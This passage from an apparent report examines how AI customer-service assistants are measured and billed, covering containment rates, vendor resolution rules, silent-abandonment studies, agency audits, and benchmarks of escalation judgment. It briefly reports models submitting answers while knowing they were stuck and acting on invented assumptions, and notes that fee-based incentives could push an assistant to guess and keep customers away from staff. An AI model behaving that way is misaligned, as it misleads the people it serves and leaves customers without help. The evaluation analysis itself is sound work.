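| Solved by the assistant | 600 | 600 |
| Passed to a person | 150 | 50 |
| Left with the problem unsolved | 250 | 350 |
| Containment rate | 85% | 95% |
| True resolution rate | 60% | 60% |
| Solved or passed to a person | 75% | 65% |

Containment has risen by ten percentage points, but the assistant has solved no more problems, and 100 people did not get help they would otherwise have received. A manager who looked only at containment would conclude that the change had worked.

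The operator's savings estimate might also reward closing a case too early. Gorgias calculates savings by multiplying the number of automated interactions by how much more a ticket costs when staff handle it than when the AI does. It counts an interaction as automated if 72 hours pass without a handover to a person, so each of the 100 customers who gave up would add to the estimated savings.

### How vendors define a billable resolution

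Several vendors charge operators for each resolution, so the definition of a resolution also determines what they earn. Intercom charges $0.99 under the rules in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. The helpdesk software vendors Zendesk and Gorgias publish their own rules. In Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explains the $2 charge for the company's Help Agent. Sierra, which builds AI agents for businesses, agrees its criteria with each operator in advance, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*.

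| Vendor | What counts as a resolution | Customer leaves silently after an answer | Case goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | The customer confirms it or asks for no more help | Charge | No charge, unless the operator's own procedure ends in a handoff |
| Zendesk | 72 hours pass without follow-up and a language model judges the request resolved | Counts against the operator's allowance only if the conversation passes the model's check | Does not count against the allowance |
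| Salesforce (Help Agent) | At least two turns, no negative final feedback, and either no escalation or positive final feedback | Charge after two hours in chat or ten minutes by voice | No charge, unless the final feedback is positive |
| Gorgias | The customer needs no person within 72 hours | Charge | Ordinary ticket fee only |
| Sierra | Criteria agreed with each operator | Depends on the contract | Usually no charge |

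A customer's confirmation is the best of these kinds of evidence, because the customer can find out whether the fix worked. But it can come too early. Fin treats "Ok thanks" as confirmation, and a broadband customer might write that before restarting the router.

Silence is weaker evidence that a case is resolved, especially when the wait is short. A customer who writes at noon about a connection that drops every evening can't know within two hours whether the fix has worked. A 72-hour wait would cover three evenings. For operators that use Fin with another company's helpdesk, Fin sets the wait at 24 hours, which would cover one.

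Zendesk's model can catch some failures that a rule based on silence alone would miss, such as a reply that didn't address the question. But it reads only the text, so a plausible fix that failed when the user tried it looks the same as one that worked. Still, Zendesk's rule seems the most careful of those published, because silence alone isn't enough for a conversation to count as resolved. Conversations that fail the check become "contained resolutions", which have not counted against the operator's allowance since Zendesk introduced its current tiers in May 2026. An older Zendesk rule could count a conversation as resolved because the user had clicked on the preview of a suggested article.

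Some of the vendors' promises are broader than their rules. Salesforce advertises no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rule Raje describes, this holds only if the customer gives negative feedback or asks for a person. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next".

Intercom is open about the same problem. Sher writes that if a frustrated customer leaves after Fin's answer without asking for more help, that counts as an assumed resolution, and the operator pays. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but it doesn't mention refunding the operator if the customer phones instead.

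Another of Intercom's rules affects exhausted users more directly. An operator can have Fin collect information before it transfers a customer. If the customer asks for a person and then stops replying without giving the information, Intercom records a resolution and charges the operator for it. Someone who has already explained the problem twice may well give up when asked for details a third time. Operators might not expect the charge, because Intercom promises on the same page that they won't pay when a customer explicitly asks for a human.

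### What per-resolution pricing encourages

Vendors defend this pricing by saying that it ties payment to results. Sierra argues that it earns money only when it completes a task, while the operator saves money or gains revenue, and concludes that "Our incentives are aligned." It contrasts this with vendors that charge for each employee who uses their software, and so lose income if their AI reduces staff numbers. Zendesk similarly warns that a bot that answers thousands of conversations without resolving them is only scaling "false success".

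The defence of payment per resolution is strong when the alternative is a fee for every conversation, which Salesforce also offers at $2. A vendor paid per conversation has little direct reason to solve the problem. But payment per resolution aligns the vendor's interests with the operator's, and the customer isn't a party to the contract.

Take the broadband customer whose only remaining fix works for one person in ten. Under Fin's default rules, Intercom earns nothing if the assistant transfers 100 such customers straight away. If the assistant suggests the fix first, it solves the problem for ten of them. Suppose half of the other 90 then leave without replying and the rest ask for a person. Intercom would collect 55 fees, 45 of them for unsolved problems.

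The operator might not object, because it would pay $0.99 for each customer who leaves silently, while a ticket that staff handle costs $3.10 plus the price of the ticket under Gorgias' savings formula.

The rules could also affect smaller decisions, such as whether the assistant asks a clarifying question. Under Fin's rules, the vendor earns a fee if the customer goes silent after an answer, but not after a clarifying question. An assistant trained to maximise fees would therefore guess more often and ask less.

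None of this shows that vendors tune their assistants to keep customers away from staff. Operators write many of the escalation rules, and an operator that loses customers may change vendor. Fin also escalates by default when it detects frustration, although Intercom earns nothing when it does. Intercom reported that resolutions rose with its escalation classifier, but this could mean either that Fin solved more problems or that more customers left without asking for help.

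A vendor that uses its own model to judge resolutions has a further conflict of interest, as Fin's buyer's guide points out. The guide tells buyers to ask who grades the conversations, whether the grades determine the bill, and what share of resolved conversations customers reopen within 24 hours. It gives Fin's average resolution rate, 76% across 12,000 customers, but no reopen rate. If that average includes assumed resolutions, as the billing rules suggest, it doesn't show how many problems Fin solved.

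### How many people leave without saying so

The best measurements of silent abandonment come from queues for human staff. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who write a message while waiting, leave without closing the chat, and are gone when an agent replies. They look the same in the company's records as customers who got a useful reply and didn't answer it. As far as the researchers know, every company counts both groups as served.

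Across 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations fell into this uncertain group, with an average of 22%. These figures are upper bounds on silent abandonment, as the paper explains, although its abstract presents the range as the actual share. For one American telecommunications company, the researchers trained a classifier on the text and other features of the conversations, and it classified about half of the uncertain customers as having left before getting help. These silent abandonments made up 12.6% of all conversations and 71.3% of all abandonments, so a company that counted only customers who closed the chat would have missed most of the people who gave up.

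These customers were waiting for a person and hadn't yet received an answer, so the percentages may not apply to people who give up on an AI assistant. Castellanos and colleagues cite a somewhat more comparable earlier study, which estimated from call lengths that 17% of customers abandoned an automated phone menu.

Silent departures also waste staff time. Agents at the telecommunications company waited for replies from customers who had already left, which reduced the system's capacity by an estimated 15.3% and cost about $5,457 per agent each year. When a customer silently leaves an AI assistant, no employee is left waiting, so the operator has less reason to notice.

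A second study, *What You Say Versus When You Say It* by Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, analysed 70,662 chats between customers and human agents at an American food delivery company in late 2021. The company's system closed 27.3% of them automatically. The researchers estimate that about 19% of all the chats closed before the customer's problem was solved.

Very few of these closures led to a visible complaint. The researchers found 436 chats in which a returning customer mentioned that an earlier chat had cut off or timed out, about 3% of the estimated number of premature closures. An operator relying on complaints would have estimated that well under 1% of chats were closed too early.

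The 19% figure is uncertain. The researchers matched 96 of the complaints to the earlier chat, trained a classifier to recognise similar chats and used it to estimate how many others were closed too soon. This assumes the 96 are typical of all premature closures, but customers who come back to complain may differ from those who don't. The standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so even if the assumption holds, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. The estimate also implies that about seven in ten automatic closures came too early, which seems high.

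The same study tested whether software can tell when a conversation has ended. One approach used only the timing of messages, modelled as a Hawkes process, in which each message makes further messages more likely for a while. In the fitted model, each message adds 24.31 to the expected rate of messages, λ, which then decays. The chance that anyone will write again is 1 − exp(−λ/39.23). That chance is at least 46% immediately after any message, even a final "thank you", and falls towards zero as the silence continues.

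The timing model therefore assigns a rising probability to a chat being over, whether the customer is satisfied or has been cut off. A rule that counts a chat as resolved after a period of silence has the same weakness.

The text was more informative. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on complete conversations, and it gave the correct outcome an average probability of close to 90% for prematurely closed chats. They also prompted two larger models, from the Llama 3 and Phi-3 families, without fine-tuning them. These did much worse, and in long conversations they were often no better than chance at recognising the end. Much stronger models are available now, so this is weak evidence about a check such as Zendesk's, but it suggests that operators should test any such check on their own conversations.

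Combining the two approaches worked better than using either alone. The timing model ran continuously, and the software ran the text model only when activity dropped. The best version averaged 3.6 checks per conversation, in conversations that averaged 12.6 messages. It could therefore be practical for an operator to check the text before closing a case.

To train and test the model on closures, the researchers had only the 96 matched premature chats and an equal number of successful ones. The customers in all 96 premature chats had come back, so the results can't show how well the model recognises someone who tries a useless fix, gives up and never returns.

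### Audits of two US agencies

The US Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits, and millions of people call its national phone line each month. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that the agency's published figures were accurate and that its performance had improved. In the year to September 2025, the agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before.

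"Served" includes calls that automation handled. These rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million, partly because of a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. The audit's figures imply that automation accounts for the whole increase in calls served, and that staff handled perhaps 10% fewer calls than the year before. The comparison is rough, because the agency changed phone systems and the auditors didn't check the earlier year's data. Until April 2025, the agency counted each automated response as a call, so someone who asked two questions counted twice, which may have inflated part of the total.

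These figures don't show how many of the automated calls solved the caller's problem. The agency surveys callers after they speak to staff, and 87% of those who answered said their issue was resolved on first contact. It doesn't offer that survey to people who dealt only with automation. To give feedback, they would have to look for a form on the agency's website.

The published waiting time was accurate too, but it described few callers' experience. The average speed of answer was about 15 minutes over the year, but this counted anyone who accepted the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), callers who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes on average. The much larger group who chose a callback waited an average of 109 minutes, although they could do other things in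 the meantime. About 25 million more calls ended without service and don't appear in the waiting times. Some of these were callbacks that the agency cancelled at the end of the day and recorded as abandoned calls.

SSA (2025) says the audit confirms that its metrics are accurate and that the average wait fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. Waits also fell for people who stayed on the line, from an average of 100 minutes to 19 over the same period, but 19 minutes is still well over twice the wait that the agency cites.

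*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (TIGTA, 2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined live chat and automated chatbots at the tax agency, the IRS. FedScoop reports that the auditors found good service in the live chats but inconsistencies in the statistical reports. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) explains that the data were too unreliable for the agency to tell whether the applications worked well.

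The auditors also found 29 chatbot responses and 44 keywords or questions for which the chatbot gave too little information or didn't recognise the enquiry, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication. A taxpayer who got one of these replies might phone instead or file an incorrect return, and a containment rate would count the incorrect return as a success. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has recommended that the agency measure whether its chatbots and voicebots resolve the taxpayer's issue.

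### Remedies and their weaknesses

Operators can correct for some premature closures by counting a case as solved only if the customer doesn't come back about it within a set period. This costs little and relies on what customers do rather than what they say. It works best when the operator can link contacts across chat, phone and email. The food delivery company's data had no customer identifiers, so the researchers had to match returning customers to their earlier chats by hand.

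An operator can improve its repeat-contact rate without solving anything by shortening the period in which a return counts or by defining "the same problem" narrowly. Its software may have the same effect by accident. Gorgias opens a new ticket when a customer replies more than three days after a chat ticket closes, so a count of reopened tickets would miss that reply. Repeat-contact rates also miss people who have given up on the company. In the Alibaba experiment, customers served only by the AI gave much lower ratings but returned no more often. Some returns are harmless, such as when an assistant asks a customer to report back after a test.

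Follow-up surveys can reach people who don't return, but only some will answer. Fin's buyer's guide puts typical response rates at 2% to 8%, and people who got help may be more willing to reply. Suppose that in the earlier example, before the operator hid the button, 8% of the 600 customers with solved problems answered a survey, but only 2% of the 250 who gave up did. With 48 replies from the first group and five from the second, the operator would conclude that the assistant had solved 91% of the cases it kept, when it had actually solved 71%.

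The choice of whom to survey can distort the result further, as it may at the Social Security Administration. Gorgias' AI report includes ratings for tickets that the AI handed to staff, but two other Gorgias reports count only tickets last assigned to the AI, so the same assistant can have two satisfaction scores. An operator would do better to survey a random sample of all customers, including those who went silent, a few days after the conversation, and to ask whether the problem is gone before asking about the assistant's manner. The operator should also publish the response rate and phone some of the people who didn't reply.

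In sampled human review, trained reviewers read or listen to a random selection of conversations. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines and judged that 52 callers, or 26%, hadn't received quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy. People staffed these lines, but the method would work equally well for an assistant's transcripts. With 200 calls, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a sample this size can reveal a large problem but not a small change from month to month.

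Reviewers can see that an assistant repeated a failed fix or ignored a request for a person, neither of which appears in a containment rate. They usually can't see whether the last fix worked after the customer left. An operator can bias the review by sampling only escalated cases, or by letting the vendor choose the conversations or the reviewers. The operator would learn more by sampling extra conversations in which the customer stopped replying after an answer, then weighting the results so that these don't count too heavily in the total.

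Some vendors have a model score every conversation instead. Intercom's CX Score covers five times as many conversations as surveys do, according to Fin's guide. But if a model consistently mistakes customers who leave politely for satisfied ones, scoring more conversations won't correct the error, so operators still need people to check a sample of its scores.

Counting a correct escalation as a success changes the incentive. In the example, the share of customers whom the assistant either helped or passed to staff fell by ten percentage points when the operator hid the button. If the operator had tracked that share, it would have seen the harm at once.

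This measure needs a strict definition of "correct", because an assistant could otherwise score 100% by transferring everyone. Reviewers should check a sample of transfers to see whether a relevant standard answer was still available, but accept any transfer the customer asked for. A transfer should count only once a staff member has replied, so that the operator can't improve its score by sending people to an empty queue. Gorgias already reports the median time between the AI's last message and the first human reply, which would help reveal such queues.

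Payment could follow the same principle. Intercom already charges its usual $0.99 when an operator's written procedure ends in a handoff, so it loses no revenue by transferring those customers to a person. But if vendors earned the same fee for every handoff, they would have a reason to transfer hard cases that the assistant could have solved with more effort. A fee that depended on reviewers' judgment would reduce this problem but lead to more disputes, which is probably one reason vendors prefer fixed rules. Raje says Salesforce chose its rules partly to minimise disagreements.

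The last remedy is to offer a random group of customers the chance to talk to a person. An operator could clearly offer this to 5% of customers after the assistant's first answer, leave the service unchanged for everyone else, and later ask both groups whether their problem was solved. If 70% of the first group said yes and only 65% of the second, the usual service was leaving about five in every 100 customers without help they could have had. None of the other remedies shows what would have happened to the same kind of customer with easier access to staff.

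The operator has to compare everyone who saw the offer with everyone who didn't. Comparing only those who accepted it would mislead, because people with harder problems are more likely to accept. To detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, the operator would need answers from about 1,400 people in each group. If 5% of people respond to the survey, it would have to go to about 28,000 people in each group. A small operator would do better to phone a random sample.

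Random offers can also give misleading results. An operator that wanted to find no benefit could word the offer vaguely or show it when the queue was long. A trial can also overstate the benefit of easier access, since staff may reply quickly to 5% of customers but couldn't do so for everyone. The operator should fix the wording, hours and outcome measure before the trial starts, and record how long people waited after accepting.

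## Testing escalation judgment

Repeat contacts, surveys and random offers to speak to a person reveal missed escalations only after they have affected customers. An operator can look for the same errors before launch by testing the assistant on cases where the right outcome is already known.

### What a test needs

A test needs labelled cases, some that require a person and some that don't, so that an assistant can't get a perfect score by transferring everybody. It also needs a rule for what counts as escalating, a penalty for each kind of error, and a way to score timing, since the same transfer is more useful on the second message than on the tenth.

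Mazza and Levi test SCOPE, their method for turning written policies into programs, on an escalation task with a clear rule. Escalation is warranted if the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, whether in the same words, in new words or as a complaint that the problem remains. Escalation has happened if the assistant's final reply connects the customer with a human agent. The assistant acted correctly if escalation was both warranted and performed, or neither.

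One program that SCOPE generated from this policy defines "connects". It accepts a live transfer, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, or a message that a person will get in touch, but not a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page. It may accept a promise that nobody has acted on, because the text of a reply can't show whether anybody has opened a case.

Like other rules that count attempts, this one is a poor measure of whether the standard answers have run out. It would mark an immediate transfer of the broadband customer as wrong. It also has no penalty for lateness, so a transfer after the eighth repetition counts as correct. A test could add a timing score like the one researchers devised for chatbot handoffs in 2020, provided it also penalised failing to make a needed transfer.

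### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents ask for help when they can't finish a task without it. Its 300 tasks are split evenly between software engineering and writing database queries. Annotators started from tasks that leading models could already do and added three to five gaps, called blockers, to each, for a total of 1,131. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as the cutoff for "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, and 22% are contradictions.

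An agent usually finds a blocker only by working on the task. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks but no access to the databases, it resolved 11% of the blockers by asking. With access, it resolved 61%. The same can happen in support, where an assistant may not learn that a fix is unavailable until a tool call fails.

The agent can question a simulated colleague, played by a language model with a list of the task's blockers. If a question targets one of the blockers, the model gives the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". In a comparison with human labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. The researchers kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model could usually solve it when given all the answers. Failures should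 therefore mostly reflect poor judgment about asking rather than a lack of skill.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that its questions resolve.

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asked one good question and then stopped would have a recall of 20% and a precision of 100%, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. Neither agent could finish the task, because that takes all five answers. Ask-F1 heavily penalises needless questions, which suits an engineer who would have to answer 50 of them, but suits a support operator less well if a missed escalation is much worse than an unnecessary one.

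The researchers also recorded how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, answers supplied | Database tasks, model has to ask | Software tasks, answers supplied | Software tasks, model has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
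| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These figures come from the paper's main table, but its text gives slightly different ones. In both sets, every model did far worse when it had to work out what to ask.

The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task, although the average task has nearly four blockers, and they acted confidently on wrong assumptions. GPT-5.4 once based a query on a database column that, according to its own background material, did not exist.

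Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing that it was stuck, but it often submitted an answer anyway. It did so in 9 of 20 database failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, a category that covers pursuing the wrong goal and making things up. It had nobody to ask in those runs, but the count was still 8 of 20 when it had the question tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but only 2.7 per software task. Only about 36% of its database questions targeted a blocker. A language model sorted the failures into types, and some groups are small, so the percentages are less reliable than the broad patterns.

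A support assistant may not notice that the standard answers have run out, in which case a list of failed fixes in its prompt may help. It may also notice and carry on regardless. A longer list will then do little, and the operator may need code that transfers the conversation to a person.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and GPT 6 Astra at 65.32. The scores are unlabelled, but they fit the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33 on the leaderboard, about half the top score, but 24% across both kinds of task in the paper. The difference is unexplained, so the leaderboard scores are best compared with each other. Progress has also been uneven, with GPT 5.6 Sol at 32.33, below the older GPT 5.5 at 39.67.

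All these results concern coding and database work. The agent asks a question, immediately gets a correct answer and carries on with the task. Nobody waits in a queue or gets annoyed, so the exchange is closer to a clarifying question than to a handoff. A model that asks an engineer excellent questions might still tell the broadband customer to restart the router when it should bring in a person.

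### A healthcare benchmark

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a choice much closer to the support assistant's. In each simulated episode, a model has to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. The 400 episodes come from 40 handwritten situations, each in five versions, with two wordings of each version. One version has complete information, and the other four have a missing fact, an outdated summary, conflicting evidence, or a danger sign that arrives after the request.

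The right action can differ between versions of the same case. For a routine request to refill a thyroid prescription, the model should answer if the information is complete and ask if the dose is missing. If the patient also mentions symptoms of an overactive thyroid, it should escalate. Since each version changes only one detail, the researchers can tell what caused a change in the model's behaviour.

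A model earns one point for each correct decision on whether to escalate, loses one for each unnecessary escalation, and loses five for each missed one. Of the 320 test episodes, 100 needed escalation. Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of the five open models tested, escalated 68 of those 100 and about four of the other 220 when its prompt included a checklist of risks. Its total was about 68 + 216 − (5 × 32) − 4 = 120, or 0.375 points per episode. A perfect model would score 1, a model that escalated everything would score −0.375, and one that never escalated would score −0.875.

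The effective weighting is three to one rather than five to one, because correct decisions also earn points. When a case needs a person, escalating scores six points more than not escalating. When it doesn't, escalating scores two points less. To maximise its expected score, a model should therefore escalate whenever the chance that a case needs a person is above 25%. Operators who borrow this scoring should check that 25% is the threshold they want.

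With the same prompt, the four smaller models missed between 46% and 97% of the escalations they should have made. The smallest was right in 91% of the episodes with complete information, but it escalated only three of the 100 cases that needed it. An operator that tested it only on episodes with complete information would not have seen this failure. Llama-3.2-3B asked a clarifying question in 70% of the cases that called for escalation.

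The prompt included a warning that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones, but this did not always help. Gemma-3-4B escalated 64 of the 100 cases without the checklist and only 52 with it, because it asked for clarification more often. These models have between 1.7 and 9.7 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to how a leading assistant of late 2026 would perform, and the test's design is more useful to an operator.

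Each model also stated how confident it was in its decision. Average confidence was between 83% and 95%, and it hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. In random pairs of one wrong and one right decision, the models were less confident in the wrong one 48% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For all five models, the best rule the researchers found using stated confidence alone left every decision unchanged.

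They had more success with software that searched the text for signs of conflict, missing information and danger. Together with stated confidence, these keyword detectors cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%. But the detectors depended on exact wording. In a small test, each one found all ten of the original phrases and none of their ten paraphrases, so recall fell from 1.00 to 0.00. The danger detector found "shortness of breath" but missed "dyspnea". The researchers chose paraphrases that avoided the detectors' search terms, which made a result of zero almost certain, and real messages would contain some of the expected phrases. Still, perfect recall on a developer's own examples means very little. A support assistant that searches for "I've already tried" would miss a customer who writes "no joy with the reset".

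The detectors also raised false alarms. One looked for "arm" followed by "numb" and found both in "pharmacy, lot number".

One author wrote all the labels, and no clinician reviewed them. The scores therefore measure how closely each model followed one person's policy, which could be medically wrong. The author accepted more than one action in 62 of the 400 episodes. When the researchers left such episodes out of the test set, the detectors no longer improved the largest model's score.

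### Transfers in τ-bench and its successors

The best-known customer-service tests measure transfers poorly. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, a simulated customer asks an agent to change an order or a flight booking. The agent passes if the database ends in exactly the right state and its replies contain any required facts. The tool that transfers a customer to a person doesn't change the database, so the score doesn't show whether the agent used it.

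If the customer was entitled to a change, an agent that transferred them unnecessarily would still fail, because nobody would have made the change. But when the correct outcome is no change, the agent can get the same score by refusing the request, transferring the customer or ignoring them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. An agent that transferred every customer immediately would also leave the database unchanged, so it should score about as well as the one that returned empty responses.

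*τ²-Bench* includes telecom tasks that the agent can't solve and has to transfer. It scores them only by checking the final state, for example whether the phone has service. Such a check can detect a transfer only if the final state records one. The benchmark can also check that each required tool call took place, which would detect a transfer directly, but the telecom tasks don't use this check. Even this check would accept a transfer made after 20 pointless steps.

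The best models in the original *τ²-Bench* experiments solved about half of the telecom tasks, but much stronger models have replaced them since early 2025. Newer scores also call for caution, because *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that the English version still contains tasks with no solution or no single correct outcome, and combines scores in a way that makes some models look better than they are. Even without these flaws, a high score would be weak evidence that a model transfers customers when it should.

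Developers of escalation tests could measure consistency as *τ-bench* does. It runs each task several times and estimates the chance that all k attempts succeed, a measure called pass^k. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on an average attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. HiL-Bench instead gives credit for one success in three attempts. A customer usually gets one conversation, so an operator should care more about consistency than about an assistant's best attempt.

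Tests, like live metrics, can count a correct transfer as a success. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) describes a judge model that chooses among five verdicts on an agent's work, including "appropriately transferred". An agent can pass by solving the problem, transferring the customer appropriately or recognising that the request is out of scope. It must also have followed its instructions closely and invented no actions. This works only if the judge identifies appropriate transfers accurately.

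### A proposed test for exhaustion

None of these benchmarks separately tests whether an assistant recognises that the standard answers have run out. The test proposed here uses pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user has already tried the standard answers. Like the healthcare benchmark, it changes one thing at a time.

The first and third rows of this table would be the basic pair for the broadband company, whose help page lists a restart and a reset. The other rows test whether the assistant is relying on shortcuts.

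| The customer's situation | Right next move |
|---|---|
| Has tried nothing | Suggest the restart |
| The restart failed, and the reset is untried | Suggest the reset |
| Both failed, with believable details | Transfer |
| Says both failed, but the router's log shows no restart for 40 days | Check the restart |
| Both failed, but the operator has added an article on evening drops | Suggest the new fix |

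An assistant that transfers anyone who mentions a failed fix will get the second row wrong. The customer's words are the same in the third and last rows and only the available answers differ, so an assistant that reacts to particular phrases will get one of the two wrong. The message from the customer who has tried nothing should be as long as the others, so it could mention something irrelevant they have already done, such as paying the bill.

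Given the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the failed fixes should be the ones the assistant is most inclined to suggest. The tester can run the fresh conversation first, note what the assistant recommends, and then have the customer who has exhausted the standard fixes report that exactly those steps failed.

The main score would be the share of pairs in which the assistant offers a standard answer to the customer who still has some to try and transfers the customer who has tried them all. An assistant that transferred everybody or nobody would score zero, and one that tossed a coin in each conversation would score about 25%. If the test scored each conversation separately, transferring everybody or nobody would get 50%.

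A second measure would be repeated advice, the number of times the assistant tells an exhausted customer to do something they have already reported doing. If the customer has said they reset their router, a bare instruction to reset it again should count, but one question about what happened during the reset shouldn't.

The test should also count the assistant's turns before the handoff. Some conversations will never reach one, and leaving them out would make a bad assistant look good. Suppose the standard answers had run out for 100 customers, and the assistant transferred 60 of them after two turns but kept the other 40 until they gave up. Its average over completed transfers would be two turns. A better measure is the share of all 100 transferred within one turn, two turns and so on. Transfers that the assistant announces without calling the tool shouldn't count.

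Each conversation also needs a polite version and an angry one. If the assistant transfers 90% of the angry customers who have tried every standard answer but only 50% of the polite ones, it is responding largely to tone. Transfers of angry customers who have tried nothing would also suggest this, unless the operator's policy is to transfer anyone who is upset. No customer in these versions should ask for a person, since that would usually be reason enough for a transfer.

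Test cases in which a customer wrongly says they have completed a step need two versions. In one, the assistant can discover the mistake by checking the router's log or asking the customer a question, and should then help with the step. In the other, nothing contradicts the customer's claim, so a transfer counts as correct. Marking such transfers wrong would encourage developers to build assistants that distrust customers.

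The two conversations in a pair stay identical only until the assistant's first reply, because the customer's responses will differ from then on. Testers could therefore score the first decision on fixed text and use simulated customers for the later turns. In some conversations, they should also place the report of failed fixes several messages back, since models often lose track of early details.

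About 200 different problems would give a margin of error of roughly six or seven percentage points on the main score. Twenty problems with ten wordings each would be much less informative, because an assistant that fails on one wording will often fail on the rest. Zheng and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their uncertainty from the 32 situations in their test set rather than the 320 episodes. The results should list each kind of error separately, so that operators can decide how much weight to give each.

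### Who can label a case

In the proposed test, the tester writes all the available answers and so knows when they have run out. Real conversations are harder to label. Experienced support staff are probably the best people to label them, because they know which fixes work and which exceptions they may grant, and outside annotators often won't know about those exceptions. Users know what they have tried and whether the problem remains, but not what else the operator could offer.

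Staff who label cases may judge a transfer unfairly if they know how the case ended. If a colleague eventually solved the problem with an obscure help article, the transfer can look unnecessary, even though the assistant's search never returned that article. Labellers should see only the information available to the assistant at each point. A separate label can record whether better search would have avoided the transfer.

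Even careful people will disagree about when a transfer is due. In an example from Mazza and Levi, a customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived. They then check the tracking page, see that somebody has signed for the parcel, and ask again. After speaking to everyone at the address, they ask a third time. The official label is that no transfer was due, because the second message turned a late parcel into a disputed delivery and so didn't count as a repetition. An early version of their program counted it and classified the case as needing a person, and many support managers would probably do the same.

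Simple agreement rates can hide this problem. Suppose two people each label 10% of conversations as needing a person. If they did so at random, they would agree 82% of the time, mostly about cases that don't need one. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. If the two labellers agree on 90% of conversations, their kappa is only 0.44.

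Labelling errors can also make a good assistant look bad. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations need a person, and that the labeller marks all 100 but also wrongly marks 5% of the other 900, for a total of 145. An assistant with perfect judgment would transfer only the 100 real cases. It would appear to have missed the other 45, and its measured recall would be 69%.

At least two people should label each case independently, and a third should settle any differences. Where reasonable people still disagree, testers can accept either action, as Zheng and colleagues did in some episodes. They should report results with and without those cases, because dropping them would leave only the easy ones. They should also record the operator's policy with each label, since a transfer that is correct at one company may be wrong at another.

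### Model judges and simulated users

Human labelling is slow, so many developers ask a language model to grade the conversations. Accuracy depends heavily on the model and the question. On the SCOPE task, calling every conversation correct would be right 51% of the time. The small model GPT-5.4-nano reached 56% when Mazza and Levi gave it the whole policy in one prompt, and 82% when their method divided the policy into narrower questions. GPT-5.5, with a high level of reasoning, reached 89% on the undivided policy. These are good results for a difficult task, but a judge that is wrong about one conversation in ten can't reliably rank two assistants that differ by a few percentage points.

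A judge that decides whether the standard answers have run out must also be able to conclude that they have. Laskar and colleagues gave models real customer conversations with three help articles each and asked which article, if any, answered the question. When none did, GPT-5.6-Luna recognised this only 28% of the time, although it picked an acceptable article in 84% of the cases that had one. Qwen-3.8-27B did best on this measure, at 77%. A judge that usually finds something relevant would mark many correct transfers as unnecessary, and an assistant with the same tendency would keep offering articles. Operators can test for this with little effort by removing the right article from a set of past cases.

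Laskar and colleagues also had models judge agents' work and measured how often their judgments matched those of two stronger models. High agreement may only mean that the models make the same mistakes. Judges that compare two responses can also be biased by the order in which they see them. GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers, preferred whichever response came first in both orders for about 46% of pairs. An operator that uses a judge to compare two assistants should show it each pair in both orders. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking evaluations of agents, includes runs on the retail tasks from *τ-bench* and could help developers examine their judges.

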